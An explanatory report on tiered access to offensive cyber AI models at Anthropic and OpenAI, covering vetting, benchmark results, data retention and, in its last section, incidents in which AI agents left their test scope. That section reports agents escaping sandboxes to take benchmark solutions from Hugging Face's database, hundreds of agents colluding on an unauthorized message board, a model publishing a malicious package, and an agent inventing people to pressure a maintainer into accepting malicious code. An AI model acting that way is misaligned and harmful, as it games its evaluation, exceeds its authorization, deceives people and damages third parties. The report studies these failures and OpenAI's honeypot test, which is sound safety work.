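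A stated bad purpose is more informative than a stated good one, because hardly anyone would falsely claim to be planning extortion. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from verified users. A stated good purpose helps only if the tester can support it with evidence that an attacker would struggle to produce. Anthropic collects this evidence outside the conversation, through the three access tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

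## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its three access tiers

Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the early version as free and open to people doing legitimate dual-use work that the filters were interrupting. The program had one access level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, while members of Project Glasswing got the more capable Mythos models. On October 6, the company merged the two programs and set up three access tiers, which its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

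All three tiers offer the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester who moves up a tier has fewer requests blocked but does not get a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use.

### What each tier allows

The table gives the rules that Anthropic had published by early December.

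| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
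| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | The same verification, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
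| User limit | None by default; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |
| Prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

This list of prohibitions omits hiding from security software, which Anthropic prohibited in July, so the company has probably relaxed that rule for approved red teams. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time under Red Team Access, such as deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

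Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, mentions regional hospitals and town utilities as candidates for Defense Access and says Red Team Access extends to ordinary IT systems in critical sectors. A red team could therefore test a power company's office network under Red Team Access but would need Specialized Access to test the equipment that keeps the grid stable.

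The account rules guard against criminals who bypass Anthropic's vetting by stealing an approved user's login. An API key, a long password that lets software call the model directly, is especially useful to a thief because it works without a person logging in. From December 15, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys and requires a login method that a fake website can't capture. Applicants attest to most of these controls. Anthropic's console enforces some of them and also counts users under Red Team and Specialized Access. If an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

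### Three applicants

Suppose the insurance company now has its own six-person red team. An administrator applies for Red Team Access on behalf of the whole company, using an Enterprise or API account. The company has to show that it runs a serious security program. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a recognized security certificate, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also names the team and its leader, gives the approximate headcount, and demonstrates the team's competence with professional certifications, published research, or a redacted report of an earlier test.

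The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the closest the program comes to checking a tester's scope. Anthropic does not ask for the approvals themselves, but that matters fairly little for an in-house team, because the company vouching for the testers owns most of the systems they attack.

A testing firm needs less paperwork if it already has public standing. It can qualify with an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security response teams), or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog of software flaws. A four-person firm with none of these needs all of the following:

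- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

These requirements are modest for an established firm, but they exclude new firms and any firm with only one certified tester. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

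The CVE route is easier, since one recent credit in the firm's name can replace the whole list. A credit shows that the firm found a real flaw and that somebody recorded it publicly, which is some evidence of responsible conduct. But AI models now find thousands of flaws, so a credit is becoming easier to earn and is weaker evidence about the firm.

An independent bug bounty hunter can get only Defense Access. She needs a paid Claude plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask her for a live selfie. She also describes her security work, and Help Net Security reports that individual researchers should have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Her application should take about two days.

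Defense Access lets a bug bounty hunter confirm that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. The rules don't define the exact boundary between the two. A crash may be enough to confirm a memory error, but a company paying for reports may want proof that an outsider can read another customer's records. Two hunters with equally good findings could therefore get quite different amounts of help, depending on what proof each company requires.

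She might get around the restriction by forming a company. The published criteria set no minimum size for a firm with a recent CVE credit, so a one-person company with such a credit would appear to qualify, though Anthropic could still refuse it. Excluding individuals is easier to defend if belonging to an organization brings real supervision, which a one-person company lacks because it has no colleague to review the work and no separate employer to control the laptop.

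### Testing for clients

Even with Red Team Access, the small firm needs further approval to test a client. Anthropic first approves organizations for internal use, which covers security work on their own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research on other people's systems. Work for customers is external use, and each service or product needs a separate approval, which Anthropic aims to process in about a week.

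The firm's usual business fits what Anthropic calls a managed service. Its own staff operate the model, review the results and give the client a finished report. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. To apply, the firm explains how the service works and who runs it, gives a security contact, and names a company officer who takes responsibility. In October, Anthropic specified that the customer must own or operate the code or systems being tested. The firm has to establish that itself, as testers did before AI. Anthropic approves the service as a whole, and its published requirements don't include submitting each client's contract.

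Companies that sell autonomous penetration testing are in a harder position. Their customers typically enter a target, start a test and read the findings, with little involvement from the vendor's staff. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of customer-facing product:

| Kind of external use | What the customer can do | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
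| Constrained product | Use a defensive product without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open, but only for Defense Access and with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, including one that lets the customer prompt the model | Not yet available |

In August, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 would soon come to partners' defense tools, but in October it was not yet reviewing applications for products of any kind. By December it was accepting applications for constrained products. This helps vendors whose products sort alerts or confirm flaws, but does little for those that sell penetration tests, because penetration testing requires Red Team Access and Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access.

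The vendor could run its tests as a managed service instead, but it would lose much of the benefit of automation. If a vendor tests 500 customers every week and a staff member needs two hours to check each report, it needs 25 people working full time just on the reports. The weekly tests that make autonomous products attractive would become considerably more expensive, though the review would also catch false findings.

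Customers might also apply for verification themselves. Anthropic offers Defense and Red Team Access through some third-party platforms built on Claude, where users link their own accounts and apply. If Anthropic allowed a penetration testing product to work this way, a bank with its own red team could use it. Small businesses without a red team have the most to gain from a cheap automated test, but they could not meet the requirements.

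Anthropic has good reason to be careful with vendors, because verifying a vendor doesn't verify its customers, and a customer may enter the address of a competitor's network. A vendor could reduce this risk by making customers prove they control a target before a test starts, for example by placing a code on the website. That check would work better for a public website than for an internal network, where a stolen password might be enough to pass it.

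Some vendors already have access for part of their work. Escape, which sells automated security testing, calls the development of offensive tools "the whole platform". Its chief technology officer, Antoine Carossio, said its access under the earlier version of the program was for research. Such a vendor can use Claude to improve its product, but it needs another approval, or another model, when a customer runs a test.

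### Did the tiers work in testing?

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards, for 50 trials per set. The table combines the results from Help Net Security with ETV Bharat's comparison figure for the model without safeguards.

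| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public, no program access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| None | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The filters clearly separate offensive operations from other work. The public version would not start any of the operations, and Defense Access stopped most of them. Under Red Team Access, the model performed as well as it did with no safeguards, so an approved penetration tester should lose little or nothing to mistaken blocks on work of this kind. (A success rate of 67.6% can't come from 50 trials scored as pass or fail, so Anthropic presumably measured it in a different set of runs.)

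The four successes under Defense Access matter because that tier is not meant for multistage attacks. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. That probably overstates the danger, because all four successes could have come from a single easy challenge, and a run of blocked attempts would give Anthropic a reason to investigate the account. Still, individuals can get Defense Access in days, and Anthropic doesn't ask them for the evidence it requires from testing firms.

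CyScenarioBench measured only how well the filters block or allow offensive work, not how often Defense Access interrupts the malware analysts and incident responders it is supposed to help. Anthropic warns that members in every tier may still encounter mistaken blocks. In a September email to a member, Anthropic (2026) described a form for disputing them and said it would review the specific block.

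According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results support only part of that conclusion, because the trials did not test whether an impostor could pass verification or what would happen if an approved user turned to crime. These risks matter most under Red Team Access because its filters stopped none of the operations in the benchmark. Safety in that tier depends on choosing trustworthy members, protecting their accounts and noticing misuse.

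### Impostors and approved users who turn

Helton compares the program to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Banks verify customers' identities, learn each customer's normal activity, and watch higher-risk accounts more closely. The program's verification could also fail in the way a bank's can. A money launderer may open an account through a real company with genuine documents, and an attacker with patience and money could similarly register a testing firm, wait a year and hire two certified testers, or buy a firm that already qualifies.

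These routes are expensive, so they would deter many ordinary criminals, but they would do much less to deter an intelligence agency. Verification also discourages misuse by approved users, because if a tester robs a client, investigators would have her employer's name and a trail of retained records. But her commands would look much like those of an honest test, and Anthropic normally hasn't seen the contract that sets the scope of her work.

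Prohibited requests should be easier to control, because Anthropic can refuse them whoever asks, but Helton's request for ransomware got through in April. The September email restated that Anthropic would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of a member's status, but it didn't show how reliably the blocking works. The CyScenarioBench results don't show this either, because they don't include the rate at which the Red Team filters catch prohibited requests.

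### Who should decide?

Anthropic, a private company, is deciding which security firms can use some of the best tools in their field. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If two testing firms compete for the same contract and only one has access, the other may have to offer a slower or less thorough test. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how it treats products that compete with Claude Security.

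Anthropic says it wants to get these capabilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can. Its reasons for refusing an applicant include work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity it can't confirm, and a legal environment in which the applicant could be forced to share access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

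Published criteria and the chance to reapply quickly make favoritism less likely than it was when companies had to lobby for a place. But several of the criteria leave Anthropic wide discretion, especially the one about legal environments, which could exclude every firm in a country regardless of the firm's own record. The published procedure doesn't allow appeals to anyone outside Anthropic. Some discretion is unavoidable, because an attacker could prepare for a completely mechanical test. An independent reviewer for rejected applications would limit the harm from Anthropic's mistakes without revealing every detail of how it detects impostors.

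CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of Specialized, the highest tier. There is a case for this, since a mistake in testing a power grid could endanger lives and a government may know about threats that a company can't see. The arrangement is more awkward for a European grid operator, which would need an American review before its testers could use the model on European equipment. The government had already cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once, in June. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible in the United States and abroad, but it sets no target for review times.

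### Data retention

Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data, so that it can monitor for misuse and have people review what its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. The data can be very sensitive, since records of a penetration test may contain working passwords, a map of the client's network and a list of unfixed flaws. Anyone who stole such records from many testers at once could use them to break into all their clients' networks.

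Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the program without data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans a service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but it was not yet generally available in early December. The existing exemption doesn't cover the four-person firm's work for clients, even though a client's contract may forbid sharing test data with anyone else.

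Dropping the requirement would remove one of the few ways to catch an approved user who turns malicious or someone using a stolen account. Customer-controlled storage is a better compromise if Anthropic can still inspect the records when something looks wrong. If customers could delete the records first, anyone misusing that access could remove the evidence.

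## OpenAI's Daybreak program and the release of a Critical-rated model to testers

Anthropic offers approved users the same models in every tier and changes only which requests it blocks. OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, also gives penetration testers a separate model that OpenAI has trained to accept offensive work. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released the latest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers, even though it rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. Because GPT-6 Cyber refuses so few requests, OpenAI has to rely mainly on vetting customers and monitoring their activity to keep criminals from using it.

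### From Trusted Access to Blue and Red

OpenAI started the program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with $10 million in model credits for defensive work and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. GPT-5.4-Cyber followed in April. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. The full version came out in June, alongside the patching tools in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided the program into two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red that month and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

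Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. The general model at the August launch was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also strong at offensive tasks. According to OpenAI, it completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Red gives access to the specialized cyber models for exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming.

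Removing the filters does not remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often OpenAI's models respond to advanced requests, such as escalating privileges or chaining several exploits.

| Access | What may still stop a request | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Filters and the model's own refusals | 1.5% |
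| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The model's own refusals | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals by the model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Very few refusals by the model | 95.0% |

On this kind of work, Blue is barely better than a public account. A penetration tester who gets approval for Blue can ask for help with reviewing code or reading logs, but the model will still turn down nearly every step of an intrusion. The pattern held for the next generation of models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% and failed only one. (One failure in a score of 95% implies about 20 tasks, so this is a small test.)

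The 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber also explains some of the frustration among testers who already had the best access OpenAI offered. OpenAI conceded that these testers had met persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates as a common problem for defenders using the leading developers' models.

### One request, several answers

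OpenAI's May announcement gives examples of how GPT-5.5's response to a request depends on the user's access. In the first, the user asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and instructions for using it. Defenders routinely write such exploits to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the conversation as a possible security risk or declines and offers a harmless substitute, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it writes the exploit and sets up a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

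The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. This time GPT-5.5 declines even with Trusted Access and proposes ways to check the user's own systems without exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live site and tries it on a local practice server.

The second request includes a web address but no evidence that the owner agreed to an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber helped because OpenAI had approved the account, though it had no more information about the target than the model that declined. OpenAI still prohibited attacks on other people's systems, but nothing in the exchange would have revealed whether an approved user was lying about the target. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorization.

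In August, OpenAI published an example request for a tool to bypass the protection of browser data stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its filters. A thief could use such data to get into the owner's online accounts, and OpenAI had said in May that it would keep blocking credential theft even for approved defenders. Red teams imitate this kind of theft with permission, so the example can be reconciled with that policy, depending on who holds the GPT-5.6-Cyber account.

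### Conditions of entry

OpenAI describes the entry conditions for Red in GPT-6 Cyber's system card, the safety report it published with the model. According to a summary of the card by the Italian site Atom Heart Magazine, an organization must prove its identity and eligibility, accept limits on what it may do and on third-party access, and pass a review of its intended uses and security practices. It must also have single sign-on, multi-factor login and managed devices, and give each user only the permissions the work requires.

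Individual researchers can join only by invitation. OpenAI checks their identity, uses a liveness test to confirm that they are real people, and assesses their professional suitability. Researchers also sign a legal attestation and turn on advanced account protection with at least one physical security key, so a phished password isn't enough to log in. By default, OpenAI accepts API connections only from approved IP addresses, which makes a stolen API key much less useful.

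The insurance company's six-person red team could probably meet these conditions about as easily as it could meet Anthropic's. Anthropic limits the independent bug bounty hunter to Defense Access, which excludes exploit development, however good her record is, whereas OpenAI could invite her to Red and give her its most permissive model. Her prospects are better at OpenAI if she is well known, but a talented newcomer unknown to the company may wait indefinitely for an invitation.

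### Security firms and their clients

Most organizations that would benefit from a penetration test have no red team and will never apply to either program. OpenAI expects to reach some of them through security firms. In June, it limited the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, CyberMaterial reported. By August, the partners included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI said these companies would use the models to protect their customers.

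A regional hospital might hire one of these partners to test its network. If the partner's staff operate the model, as in Anthropic's managed services, the hospital receives a list of confirmed weaknesses and recommended fixes, and OpenAI does not need to vet the hospital's employees or rely on the security of their laptops. If a partner instead builds a model into a product that clients run themselves, the risk depends on how much the client can direct the model. OpenAI's August announcement included no rule about that level of control.

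Clients can also benefit without a penetration test. According to OpenAI's May announcement, network operators use the models to write rules that block an attack before customers install a patch. Other partners search clients' records for signs that someone has already exploited a flaw, or stop programmers from adding compromised software to their products. A health care organization that takes more than a year to install a patch may benefit more from a blocking rule that arrives within days than from another report of the flaw.

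Large security firms therefore gain first, followed by clients who can afford them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, it said the rest of the tier would get access over the following weeks. CNA reported that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers on the same day, so those still waiting had a permissive model to use. A four-person testing firm outside Red had to compete with approved firms that could automate work it still did by hand.

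Blue users wait longest. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The disadvantage depends on their work. Blue refuses the central part of a penetration tester's job, but it may be the better choice for a team that mostly finds and reports flaws in its own code. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws and writing reports on them, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were shorter and less detailed. Sol also did best on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. The Next Web concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at the narrow offensive task but not at everything around it.

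SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so his experience may not be typical, but it gives some idea of what a firm outside the program could be missing.

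### What GPT-6 Cyber can do

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in security work. OpenAI rated both models Critical, the level for a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help, or devise new attack strategies by itself. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber lower, at High. The table combines scores from ETV Bharat and Atom Heart Magazine.

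| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a given flaw into a working exploit | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| ExploitGym, hardened version | The same, against stronger protection | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in the JavaScript engines of two browsers | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Web penetration testing | Find the flaws in websites (score is recall) | 40.3% | 32.0% |
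| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 11 of 11 scenarios solved at least once | 8 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber | Break into real products with no planted flaws | 90 of 288 | 96 of 288 |

The previous specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, so GPT-6 Cyber's score was about 50% higher. Most of the gain seems to come from the newer underlying model, since Astra alone scored ten points more than GPT-5.6 Cyber and the specialized training added another six.

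ExploitGym scores can be compared only within the same version of the test, so older scores are a poor guide to progress. CyberMaterial gave GPT-5.5-Cyber's score in June as 39.5%, higher than its successor's 32.1%, yet OpenAI said in August that the successor had done better. OpenAI had by then built its own version of the test, which runs in isolated environments, and this probably explains the discrepancy.

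The CyScenarioBench result is impressive, but "at least once" is a generous measure, since a model that usually fails may still succeed once in many attempts. One success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed. A testing firm needs more reliability because it has to pay for failed attempts and may have only one week on the client's network.

The specialized model did slightly worse than its parent on only one test in the table, FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Cyber also failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that models get no hint about where to look, so specialized training may help more with exploiting a flaw than with finding a way into an unfamiliar system. In September, Irregular counted 86 successes for Astra on 226 challenges. The benchmark has since grown, so the two totals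 aren't directly comparable.

The model can fail the hardest challenges and still be rated Critical, because OpenAI's definition requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them. The flaws it found in Firefox and its exploits for the Linux kernel are better evidence on that point. The security company Dragos put a model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee of Dragos, who said the model separated the plant's control equipment from its ordinary computers by itself. It then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. An attacker who understood the relay settings would know more about how to damage the grid, so the plant's owner would want to learn of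 the flaws before an attacker did.

GPT-6 Cyber's recall in web penetration testing was about 40%, meaning it missed about 60% of the flaws present. A website owner who relied on it alone would have a false sense of security, though without a human score on the same sites, it isn't clear that a professional would have found more.

GPT-6 Cyber now refuses few authorized requests. In OpenAI's tests, it complied with 100% of those for general security work and patching, 96% for exploit development and 97% for red teaming. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's separate checks for high-risk assistance could stop more requests. OpenAI had labeled the test requests as authorized, but the model would presumably comply almost as often if a criminal who could get an account wrote the same ones.

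### Can vetting make the risk small enough?

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies that standard to three models rated High, each with safeguards matched to its abilities. The word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to decide how much risk may remain.

The framework lets OpenAI rely on refusals, monitoring or trustworthy users, and for GPT-6 Cyber the company has largely stopped relying on refusals. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the company trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent. But a skilled impostor's requests would look like a tester's, and the model complies with nearly all of those. OpenAI's case therefore depends on vetting and monitoring.

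OpenAI's case for releasing the model to a small group is reasonable. The vetted customers have reputations to lose, a thief would need a physical key or an approved internet address as well as a password, and OpenAI monitors for actions outside a user's authorization. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior. OpenAI adds that attackers will soon have similar abilities and that defenders have little time to prepare. The company does not claim to prevent all misuse, which it says no system could guarantee without severely affecting defensive uses.

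A larger group is harder to defend in the same way. Suppose that each account has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of belonging to a criminal or being taken over by one. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 2% with 40 accounts and about 86% with 4,000. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, though GPT-6 Cyber went first to only some Red customers. As access expands, OpenAI has to rely less on keeping every impostor out and more on catching one quickly. A single case of misuse need not cause severe harm, but the related GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy suggest that a day with GPT-6 Cyber may be long enough for a serious intrusion.

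Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has restricted access too much or too little. The researchers who complained to TechCrunch want more access. Their argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because refusing those tasks does little to stop attackers. It is weaker for GPT-6 Cyber's most advanced work, for which attackers may have no equivalent model. So the complaint supports loosening Blue's restrictions on routine exploits more than giving everyone in Blue the Red models.

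The case for more caution is that the 2025 version of the framework contains no standard for judging the safeguards on a Critical model. In August, the ratings still seemed to determine which models customers could use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High, three days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By November, approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model more permissive than the public Astra. Better safeguards may justify the change, but without a written standard, nobody can say what evidence would have led OpenAI to keep GPT-6 Cyber inside the company.

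One recommended safeguard also looks weaker against this model than against earlier ones. OpenAI advises customers to run its cyber models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched its software and tightened its network restrictions. A small testing firm might not know that its own sandbox has the same flaws.

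### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the model's abilities fairly well. Mozilla confirmed the severity of the Firefox flaws, Irregular ran its own benchmarks, and AISI tested the parent model on Zero Energy. These organizations worked with OpenAI or depended on it for access, but anyone can examine a published patch. Mathur reported that AISI said an attacker would still face important barriers in practice, including the safeguards and monitoring around the models. Red customers face fewer of those safeguards by design, so monitoring matters more for them.

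The safeguards are harder to assess from outside. Dragos tested them in its laboratory with requests ranging from mapping a network to taking unauthorized control of devices, and OpenAI then refined the safeguards. The changes show that the test was worthwhile, but to judge the safeguards, an outsider would also need to know how many of the dangerous requests got through before and after the changes.

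Vetting is the hardest to check, because the evidence is private applications and OpenAI's decisions about them. A long period without known misuse would be only weak evidence that vetting works, since a careful intruder may go unnoticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's tests of Astra's behavior does not establish reliability across settings.

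An independent auditor could get stronger evidence by trying to get past OpenAI's vetting. With OpenAI's agreement, the auditor could set up a plausible testing firm with forged references, apply for Red, and record whether the application succeeded. It could then use an approved account to attack a practice network that its supposed client didn't own, and measure how long OpenAI took to notice. Banks and airports run similar undercover tests on their own staff. If the auditor published the share of impostors approved and the median time to detection, OpenAI could estimate the risk of admitting another thousand customers, and outsiders could check its reasoning.

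## Authorized tests that reached unauthorized systems

Vetting can establish who a customer is, but an autonomous agent may still attack systems the customer never authorized it to touch. In July 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, all disclosed or discovered that agents had left their scope during tests. Any access program would have admitted these organizations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists malicious users and unauthorized action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, and checks on customers address only the first.

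### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off to measure their maximum capability.

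According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke out of the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark, and took some from its production database. They also got into one account on each of four other online services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to a commentary in SC Media.

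OpenAI's first account described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on a company that had no part in the test.

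### Errors in the environment and choices by the agent

The case at Irregular was much simpler. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one challenge, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the site through a basic flaw and used login details it found there. OpenAI (2026) says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, and that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

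Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real organizations from third-party test environments. In one, a model solved a challenge by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and outside computers downloaded and ran it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) puts the number of computers at 15. Two of the organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the activity.

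SC Media reports that Irregular later found that a single problem in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers had disclosed. OpenAI's case, and probably Anthropic's, therefore came from one faulty environment rather than from independent failures.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that involved far more deception. It covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence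 of real-world harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

| Case | Error in the environment | Choice by the agent | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Isolation that the agents could defeat | Breaking out and attacking an outside company | Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts elsewhere |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | An accidental internet connection and a target name that matched a real site | Little, if it took the site for its target | The site's owner |
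| Anthropic's review | Test environments that could reach real systems | In one case, publishing a malicious package | Three organizations, according to Anthropic |
| AISI's simulated networks | Open internet with no rules for its use, some faulty instructions and no live monitoring | Inventing identities and sending malicious code to strangers | Open-source maintainers, GitHub and its users |

A human tester given Irregular's instructions might well have attacked the same website, and NIST warns testers about this kind of mistake. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to excuse, because nothing in the task pointed to that company and a professional would have had several chances to stop.

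AISI's case falls between the two. Its instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. But agents also left their scope in some runs with correct instructions, and no sensible reading of the task allowed them to deceive a stranger.

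The distinction matters to a client because the two problems need different fixes. Irregular can correct a faulty environment once it knows about the fault, but an agent's tendency to look for ways around its limits persists on every client's network.

### How often agents attack a decoy

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of this tendency from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. It planted a second piece of hidden text, a decoy or "honeypot", in the software that runs the test. OpenAI says reaching the honeypot takes about as much work as solving one of the easier problems. An agent that attacks the honeypot has gone outside its scope, no matter how many honest attempts at the assigned problem have failed.

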